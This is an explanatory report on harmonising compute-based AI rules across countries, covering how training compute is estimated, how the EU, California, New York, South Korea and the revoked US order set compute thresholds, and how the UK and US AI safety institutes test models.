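# Harmonising compute governance across countries, and the cooperation between the US and UK AI Safety Institutes

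## Background on computing power, AI rules and the two institutes

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power to govern artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. Such a rule might require a developer to report a very large training run, or bar a chip company from selling its best products abroad. Governments have mostly written these rules separately, each for its own territory, although the chips, the leading AI companies and the people who know how to test AI models are in different countries. Harmonisation means making the national rules alike or at least compatible, and can range from sharing a definition to sharing enforcement. The closest existing example of governments cooperating on advanced AI is the partnership between the UK and US AI Safety Institutes,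 public testing bodies that both date from around the time of a summit in November 2023.

### Training, running and counting

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training, the developer runs the model with its parameters fixed, a stage called inference.

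A training run takes far more compute than any single answer, but a popular model produces a great many answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that inference uses most AI compute overall. The company figures behind that judgement are old: Google put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use for 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its workload. Rules still tend to focus on training, and the paper makes a good argument for this. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so a regulator is unlikely to find every copy, especially after someone has stolen the parameters or posted them online. Training happens before those copies exist and is hard to hide.

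A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while hardware speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The similar names cause a fair amount of confusion.

For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from two steps. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as much, which adds another 4 FLOP. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with size, derives the factor this way, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of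 the emissions from AI training, credits the approximation to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A data centre that performed 10^20 FLOP per second would need 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, with its chips in constant use. The run would take longer in practice because chips are idle some of the time.

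Much of this calculation's appeal for a regulator is that it needs only two numbers, but it is rough. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a more detailed count for Meta's Llama 2 models was 12% higher than the shortcut's result for the smallest version and 20% higher for the largest. Adding 20% to the worked example brings the total to 4.3 × 10^25, so the model would exceed a legal limit of 4 × 10^25 under the higher estimate but not under the shortcut.

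Counting the wrong parameters causes a much bigger error. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3, uses 3 FLOP per parameter per token for Google's T5 models instead of the usual 6, because only half their parameters are active for any given token. Many newer models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, as many as the worked example, but only 13 billion are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) therefore puts its training on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to training compute. By the same method, Qwen3-8B, with a fiftieth of the parameters, took slightly more compute than Trinity Large (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP), because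 all 8 billion are active and it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Training continues after the first long run, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the training software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for this stage separately, as one forward pass to generate the attempts, a second to compare them with a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training step on the result. These take 2, 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, or roughly 10 in total. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that such later stages typically need much less compute than the first. Legislators who put "training compute" into a law still have to decide whether the later stages count.

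The case for governments using the amount of computation behind an AI model as a sign of danger rests on scaling laws. These equations describe how a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Developers have invested heavily in the expectation that this pattern will continue. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months over the 13 years before their paper, growing by a factor of about 350 million. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference with bigger budgets and more chips.

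But the curves describe average prediction error, and a model can gain a particular skill suddenly. Better algorithms also let later developers reach the same ability with less compute, and a small specialised model may be dangerous in a narrow field such as biology. The paper calls training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do. That seems right, and it limits how far a rule can rely on training compute alone.

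### What makes compute governable

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues single it out because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a handful of companies control its supply chain.

The computing sites used for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, are detectable because they are so large. Each model needs thousands of specialised chips working together, along with enough power and cooling to run them. In the paper's example, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before any cooling. An estimate in the paper puts the number of data centres on the scale of the largest cloud companies' sites, above 100 megawatts, at only about 140 in 2023. However, a satellite image does not show what the chips inside a building are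 computing, and most large data centres run plenty of software unrelated to AI, so an inspector needs the owner's records to find out how the chips are being used.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. A chip also has finite capacity, so one user's work displaces another's. Published algorithms and datasets have neither feature, because anyone can copy them easily. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

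Compute hardware is quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. The claim is weaker for training runs. Methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised, as the paper acknowledges, and the thirty-fold gap for Trinity Large shows how much the result can depend on the convention used.

The supply chain narrows at three points, each in a different country. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that data centres use for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for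 the most advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung of South Korea making the rest. These figures are several years old, and Sastry and colleagues expected that the market could change. Further down the chain, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the rental of computing power outside China.

The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and gives none of the other inputs a single "high". These ratings are the judgement of its 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, rather than measurements, and they concern what governments could do in principle. The paper also lists risks: the features that let a regulator see and withhold compute can expose trade secrets, intrude on privacy and concentrate power in the few states that host the bottlenecks. Geography complicates harmonisation, because the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands can each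 restrict the supply chain alone, while most countries cannot restrict it at all. Britain holds none of these three bottlenecks, but it has built expertise in testing.

### The two institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a state-backed research body whose main job is to evaluate advanced AI systems. According to the same document, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The institute sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says its work includes testing leading models before their public release. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as techUK's *The UK’s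 AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records, and kept the initials AISI.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. A wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, dates its announcement to the Bletchley summit and its first change of name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is the same body under all three names, and this report calls it the US centre. Like the British institute, it tests models but does not regulate anyone. NIST's *Center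 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre also writes guidance, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for public comment in November 2026 on measuring how much AI help increases what people can do. Another of its tasks, an unusual one for a partner in harmonisation, is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

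### Trigger, check and consequence

Chips and testing institutes are connected through the rules that govern AI. To have any effect, a rule needs three parts: a trigger that determines which models or companies it covers, a check that establishes the facts about them, and a consequence if the check finds a problem, such as a fine or an order to delay a release.

Governments often use training compute to decide which AI models a rule covers. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute has a practical advantage over any measure of danger, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A compute threshold only helps a government decide which models to examine.

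The check then covers two things that require different skills. The first is whether the developer reported its compute honestly, which involves examining chips, electricity use and data-centre records. The second is what the finished model can do, which the institutes test. The UK government gave two strong reasons for having public testers: outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and tests that bear on national security draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold. In the same document, however, the government admits that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards work, so a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that does.

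Neither body can enforce rules on AI developers. The British institute has no regulatory powers, and the US centre relies on voluntary agreements with companies. If either finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and its own government, but only a legislature, regulator or court can impose compulsory measures. A government could also use compute to enforce rules by ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer who breaks them, but that order would still rest on some country's law.

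The trigger, the check and the consequence differ a good deal in how hard they are for countries to align. Two parliaments can adopt the same trigger by using the same number and the same method of counting. They can share a check if the developer lets a foreign tester in and both governments trust the result. The consequence is much harder to share, because it depends on authority over a company or a building. A British regulator cannot halt a training run in Texas, although it might be able to restrict what the company later sells in Britain.

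## Why countries might align their rules on computing power, and why they might not

A developer can train a model in one country and have users in a hundred others, so a badly tested model may harm people whose government had no say in the testing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list cross-border harm among several problems that get harder when countries do not coordinate. Companies may also relocate to avoid strict rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate well, and incompatible standards can split markets. They also write that coordination constrains sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can take long negotiations. They do not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and a general answer seems impossible because both depend on how far countries align their rules.

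### Degrees of alignment

| Degree | What the countries share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The meaning of terms and the method of counting | Both count reinforcement learning as part of training compute |
| Shared reporting formats | What a company files, and in what form | One form for the location and capacity of a large computing cluster |
| Mutual recognition | Acceptance of each other's checks | One government accepts the other's test of a model in place of its own |
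| Identical rules | The same duties, thresholds and exemptions | Both require safety tests above 10^25 FLOP |
| Joint enforcement | The power to investigate and punish | Both cut off chips to a company that breaks the rule in either country |

Shared definitions and formats still let each government decide how much to demand. *Enhancing Global AI Governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a slightly more ambitious Global Compute Registry, whose members would also have to make reporting mandatory. Anyone with a large cluster in a member state would have to declare its location and capacity, and any transfer of it to a non-member.

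The table ranks forms of alignment only roughly. Mutual recognition can work between countries with quite different laws. Identical laws can also be applied differently. The EU's AI Act is a single text for 27 member states, but *MARLA* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the act, warns that authorities who apply the same obligation differently may get "functionally different regulatory outcomes". *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies a risk that companies will exploit such differences within the Union.

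### When a developer would move

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies to help regulate AI, argues that a country acting alone risks pushing both cloud providers and their customers to countries with laxer rules. Lawyers call such moves regulatory arbitrage. The country would lose the business, and its regulators would no longer be able to see what the developers were doing. A developer would move only if suitable chips were available elsewhere, it could use them, and the savings exceeded the cost of moving. The paper makes a good case that developers can easily use chips abroad, because the big providers already run data centres in many countries and customers reach them over a network. A company can therefore move a training run without moving its staff.

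A small hypothetical model helps with the money. Suppose a developer plans a training run that costs $1 billion. Complying with the rules at home would cost $50 million in tests, paperwork and delay, and moving the run to a country with no such rules would cost $30 million. Moving saves $20 million, or 2% of the cost of the run, so a developer who looks only at cost will leave. More generally, it leaves when

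$$c_h - c_a > m$$

Here c_h is the cost of complying at home, c_a is the cost of complying abroad and m is the cost of moving.

If both countries adopt the home country's rule, complying costs the developer $50 million in either place. Moving would add $30 million, so the developer stays. The rules do not have to be identical for this to work. If complying abroad cost only $20 million, the developer would save $30 million on compliance but spend the same amount on moving. Enforcement matters more than wording, since complying costs almost nothing in a country that copies the law but never enforces it.

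Suppose complying with a common rule costs a developer $50 million per training run, and moving to a large country outside the agreement, with plenty of chips, costs $30 million. The developer would still save money by leaving, and ten more signatories would make no difference while that country remained open. If a shortage of chips or electricity there raised the cost of moving to $60 million, the developer would stay. Small tax havens are therefore a poor comparison, because frontier training needs a large supply of both. However, a foreign base can serve for many runs. Even if it cost $120 million to set up, three runs that each avoided $50 million of compliance would pay for it.

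Moving the training run would often avoid only part of the compliance cost, not all of it as the model assumes. The AI Act covers systems that companies place on the EU market, so a developer that trains in Texas and sells in Paris still has to comply. If $40 million of the $50 million came from rules on selling the system and only $10 million from rules on training it, moving would save less than it cost. The developer could instead leave the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in an article on the politics of AI regulation, note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe. The relocation argument is therefore strongest for rules on training itself, and for people who never meant to sell openly in the strict country. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that malicious actors and high-risk projects will move wherever scrutiny is lowest.

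The size of the real costs is an open question, and the same paper calls for research on how readily businesses would move. Some of the evidence industry offers is thin. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British technology network, in which 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move does not commit founders to making one, and the submission that reported the survey stressed shortages of capital and talent, which a common rule on compute would not fix.

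### Chips, duplicated duties and rivals

The chip supply chain gives countries another reason to work together. A chip designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan may end up in a data centre in a third country, rented by a customer in a fourth, and no single government sees the whole journey. Each country that controls a bottleneck in the chain can block sales alone, but keeping a restriction working requires something close to joint enforcement, since Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and the growth of separate supply chains among the likely responses. Tracking the chips also takes partners, who need shared definitions and reporting formats.

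*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine policy areas by how much states would gain from handling them internationally. It finds strong benefits for overseeing compute providers and evaluating models, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. This fits the point about bottlenecks, since a country that controls a bottleneck can act alone on chips, whereas no single regulator can oversee all of a cloud company with data centres on several continents. The paper's four criteria are the same as the four problems listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Stephen Clare worked on both, so they should not count as independent support.

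Companies that operate in many countries also have to repeat similar work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, while Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act sorted them by impact. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that duties in the United States are spread over 50 state legislatures and several federal agencies, with no published guide to how they fit together.

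Countries' rules may often duplicate each other rather than conflict. *SCITUS* (2026), a compliance framework for Canada, maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions and finds that differently worded duties often serve the same function, such as setting up a committee to oversee AI. But this finding depends on how abstractly the duties are described. Two laws may both require "reports on large training runs" but count training compute by methods whose totals differ thirty-fold.

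Where rules duplicate work, two governments could remove a developer's incentive to leave without writing the same law, through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's test results. Suppose $25 million of the hypothetical developer's $50 million bill pays for repeating tests it has already done for another market. If the home government accepted those results, its rules would cost the developer $25 million, less than the $30 million cost of moving.

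*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes another alternative to identical laws. Governments would license private regulators, and a company that chose a regulator licensed in several countries would gain access to all those markets. Each government would keep its own goals and license only the regulators that met them. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on governments being willing to withdraw licences.

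Aligning rules is harder when countries' laws conflict. If the United States required cloud companies to report on foreign customers, a provider that complied might break European privacy law. The European Court of Justice has already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the US, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a provider could instead report to the allied government in whose country the customer is based, which would then exchange some information with the US government. The two countries would need a common reporting scheme and some trust, but not the same privacy law.

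The remaining argument for alignment is that rivalry may keep a government from adopting a rule alone, even one it thinks sensible, because it fears a competitor will pull ahead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". If two rivals would each prefer restraint by both to a race, but neither trusts the other to hold back, a common rule could let them agree to that restraint. This assumes that rules slow developers down, that a lead is worth having, and that the rival would keep its word.

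Abiri disputes how much a lead over China is worth and how much regulation slows development. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead won by deregulation would not last. China has also had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for a compulsory security assessment. The delay is good evidence that Chinese developers face restraints too, but it weakens the claim that regulation slows development only a little, because six months is a long time in a field where leads shrink within about a year.

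If Abiri is right, a country can regulate alone without much strategic disadvantage, and fear of rivals is no longer a reason to align. If he is wrong, the alignment has to be very strong, because a shared definition will not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe what such alignment might look like, with a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a compute threshold. They compare it to taxation, in which a law sets the rate, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. They argue that enforcement without verification invites covert evasion, but acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready and that the political will may be missing. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

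### The case for keeping rules different

When governments try different rules, they can learn from one another's results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the loss of this experimentation as a drawback of coordination, and it is a serious one when nobody has much experience of regulating frontier models. However, a rule that works in one country may fail in another, because states differ widely in ideology, economic system and style of government, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* stresses. Governments also need comparable results. If one country counts all of a model's parameters and another only the active ones, nobody can tell whose threshold worked better. The benefits of experimentation are therefore a reason to avoid identical rules but to share definitions and reporting formats.

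Defenders of a shared law reply that legislators can build learning into it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) examines how the AI Act does this, partly through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision and regulators learn from the results. A sandbox can show officials how to apply the existing law, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a different law would have worked better.

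A shared measure can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. For example, developers can now improve a model by using more compute at inference, which a training threshold does not count. If countries use different triggers, one of them might catch a model that a shared trigger would miss everywhere. Changing a shared threshold also takes a new negotiation.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, guided by tests of what models can do. For example, if a new model matched last year's best with half the compute, the panel might halve the threshold. They point to the AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without a new law. That works because the member states already share a legislature and an executive. Britain, China and the United States have no common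 body with such a power. They could agree on how to count compute and let each country set its own threshold. This would keep a badly chosen threshold from spreading, but it would not stop the error of relying on compute from spreading.

Alignment may also mean accepting the strongest country's terms, sometimes through the market. In the "Brussels effect", companies adopt a large market's strict standard everywhere because making several versions would cost more. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

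A blunter method is to restrict access to chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* discusses a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to countries that refused to adopt the oversight scheme. Countries that joined under this pressure would hardly be choosing the rules freely. The approach is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, whose standards countries must meet to keep full access to American banks. The paper warns that a chip club could hurt the US semiconductor industry and would work only while its members kept their technical lead.

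Countries could align their standards and leave the law to each state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether countries meet agreed standards of oversight, and help them do so through their own regulators. Someone would still have to write those standards. Lancieri and colleagues cite merger control as a precedent for bargaining over rules, because competition authorities brought theirs closer together through the OECD and a network of their own. But each large jurisdiction had something to bargain with, because it could block an international merger. Few governments have that kind of power over a frontier AI developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

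Companies could also end up setting the terms. They have good reason to want one set of rules instead of thirty, and a weak set would cost them the least. Lancieri and colleagues call this the "real and ultimate risk" of harmonisation.

Countries with little computing power have the most to lose from a chip club. A government might want to join but be too poor to staff the oversight scheme, and its universities and companies would then lose access to chips. Countries inside the club could suffer too, since the largest cloud companies can comply with new duties more easily than smaller ones.

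Trusted checks could widen access to computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that an internationally accepted way to verify developers' claims could make it easier to share AI technology and distribute its benefits more fairly. This is plausible, because a supplier has less reason to refuse a buyer if it can check how the buyer uses the chips. But checks would not oblige anyone to sell chips, so a country with little compute would be wise to ask for guaranteed access in any agreement to align rules.

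Several governments are building their own supply of computing power as a hedge. *Governing Through the Cloud* names India, Japan and the UK, and suggests that greater self-reliance could reduce their interest in common rules. Lancieri and colleagues predict that countries will insist on independence over computing infrastructure and cooperate only where they see a clear economic benefit. Lancieri (2025), a longer academic version of their argument in *AI regulation*, describes the push for harmonisation as forming around clubs of countries with similar interests. If these predictions are right, governments will resist common rules on cloud computing, one of the areas where Dennis and colleagues found that they had most to gain.

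## How different laws use training compute as a threshold

Governments may resist common rules on cloud computing, but several already have AI laws that attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the one used in California, New York and South Korea. The laws also differ in what they count, so the same model can have a different total under each.

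### The laws side by side

The EU's AI Act sets the European threshold but gives little detail on how to measure compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide that detail. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws.

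| Law | Threshold | What counts | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for a presumption of systemic risk | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents; larger companies also publish and follow a safety framework |
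| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Close to California's definition | $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree, plus tests of how advanced and how risky the system is | Cumulative training compute | None for these duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the science ministry |
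| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |

The EU also has a lower threshold. The Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", meaning able to do a wide range of tasks competently, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3%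 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California uses revenue to decide how much a company must do. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company with revenue above $500 million must also explain publicly how it handles catastrophic risk and send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

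The American executive order lasted less than 15 months, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits it with showing that governments can administer compute reporting. This is fair for companies that cooperate. However, the order ended too soon to show much about companies that wanted to hide something, and Ansari acknowledges that nobody tested the reports' accuracy under those conditions.

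Britain has no compute threshold. Its AI Safety Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so the government has no threshold to update, but the testing depends on companies continuing to take part. China's 2023 rules on generative AI regulate services rather than training runs. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion needs a security assessment, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. A small public chatbot can therefore need an assessment when a much larger model used only inside a company does not.

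### One model under each law

The 400-billion-parameter model from the background section, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. It exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP more than threefold, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. Open-source release exempts models below the systemic-risk threshold from some duties, but it would not exempt this model.

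In California the same model reaches 36% of the threshold, so it is not a frontier model and triggers no mandatory report, though the state encourages developers to report critical incidents involving such models. The thresholds in New York and South Korea would also exclude it, as would the American executive order have done unless the developer had trained the model mainly on biological data. Britain's institute could ask to test it, and whether China's rules applied would depend on who could use it.

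Further training could change the result in California. The developer would need another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26. Reinforcement learning takes roughly 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, as noted earlier, so reaching the threshold this way would mean generating and training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than was used in the model's first training run.

A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed every threshold in the table, but governments would learn about it at different times. The Commission should hear before training starts, while California requires a report only when the developer releases the model. However, California regulates more of what companies do before release, because it requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. The EU's duties depend on a model being placed on the market. The Commission interprets this to include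 internal use that is essential to a service for customers or that affects people's rights in the EU, but a model that a company uses only for its own research would probably not count.

### What goes into the total

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. A provider can count the operations that the model's design requires, which for ordinary dense language models means the 6ND shortcut, or it can start from the hardware:

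$$C = N_{\text{chips}} \times L \times H \times U$$

The first term is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same speed and utilisation, a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about 12 weeks.

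The Commission limits the 6ND shortcut to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the provider has to work out how many operations each pass takes. Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, is therefore only a general-purpose model in the EU. Counting all its parameters would have put it well above the systemic-risk threshold.

Estimates may be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be on either side of the European threshold. This margin of error seems tolerable when the threshold is a round number, although a developer just below it has a reason to choose the method that gives the lower result.

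The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that an AI model produces for training, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to get those ten.

The Commission treats distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", more generously. It leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, even though the student gets much of its ability from the teacher. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes all 15 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 40 billion parameters, the student's own training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the student's total is about 1.6 × 10^25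 and it crosses the European threshold. If the teacher writes only a tenth of the text, the total drops to 4.8 × 10^24 and the student stays below. The student also stays below if the teacher writes all the text but the text is public, because the compute used to write it then doesn't count. This exception exists because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text, but it leaves two equally capable students on opposite sides of the threshold.

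When developers combine existing models, for example by averaging their parameters, the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore produces one above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, or training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

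California's text is much shorter. It explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but contains nothing on synthetic data, distillation or merged models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This would cover a capable distilled model that the EU's method misses, but the regulator would need to know which model the developer distilled it from.

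The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider once the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, this limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company modifying a systemic-risk model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that crosses the limit has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

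The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large. This is a weakness in the rule, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and make it considerably more dangerous. The one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk, but a company that checks only its compute would conclude that the rule did not apply to it.

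In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the full threshold amount of compute. That wording seems to exclude businesses that fine-tune somebody else's frontier model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some of these businesses. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have applied to fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and it limited the main 10^26 test to models that cost over $100 million to train.

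### How well compute tracks danger

Even a perfect count measures only how much work went into training, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same work. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until a capability that needs C_0 FLOP today needs only C_1 is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold, the same reduction will take about 1.3 years. The slower rate is close to the one in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months would put the tenfold reduction at between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

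By the same formula, a developer who repeated the 3.6 × 10^25 run with better methods could match a model trained today at California's threshold of 10^26 in about 11 months at the threefold rate, or seven at the sixfold rate. The developer would still have no obligations under California's law, because the new run would use less compute than the threshold.

Compute used to run a model adds to the problem. A developer can have a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which often improves results in mathematics and programming. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. A billion of the longer answers would use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as the training run. None of this compute counts towards a training threshold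 unless the developer trains a model on the output.

If longer reasoning improves a model as much as tripling its training compute, a capability that used to need 10^26 FLOP of training would immediately need only 3.3 × 10^25. If training efficiency then triples each year, the requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP after 1.1 years instead of 2.1. With sixfold yearly gains, it does so after about eight months. The threefold benefit from reasoning is an assumption, and the real benefit varies a great deal between tasks. Longer reasoning also adds to the user's cost for every answer, whereas an improvement in training does not.

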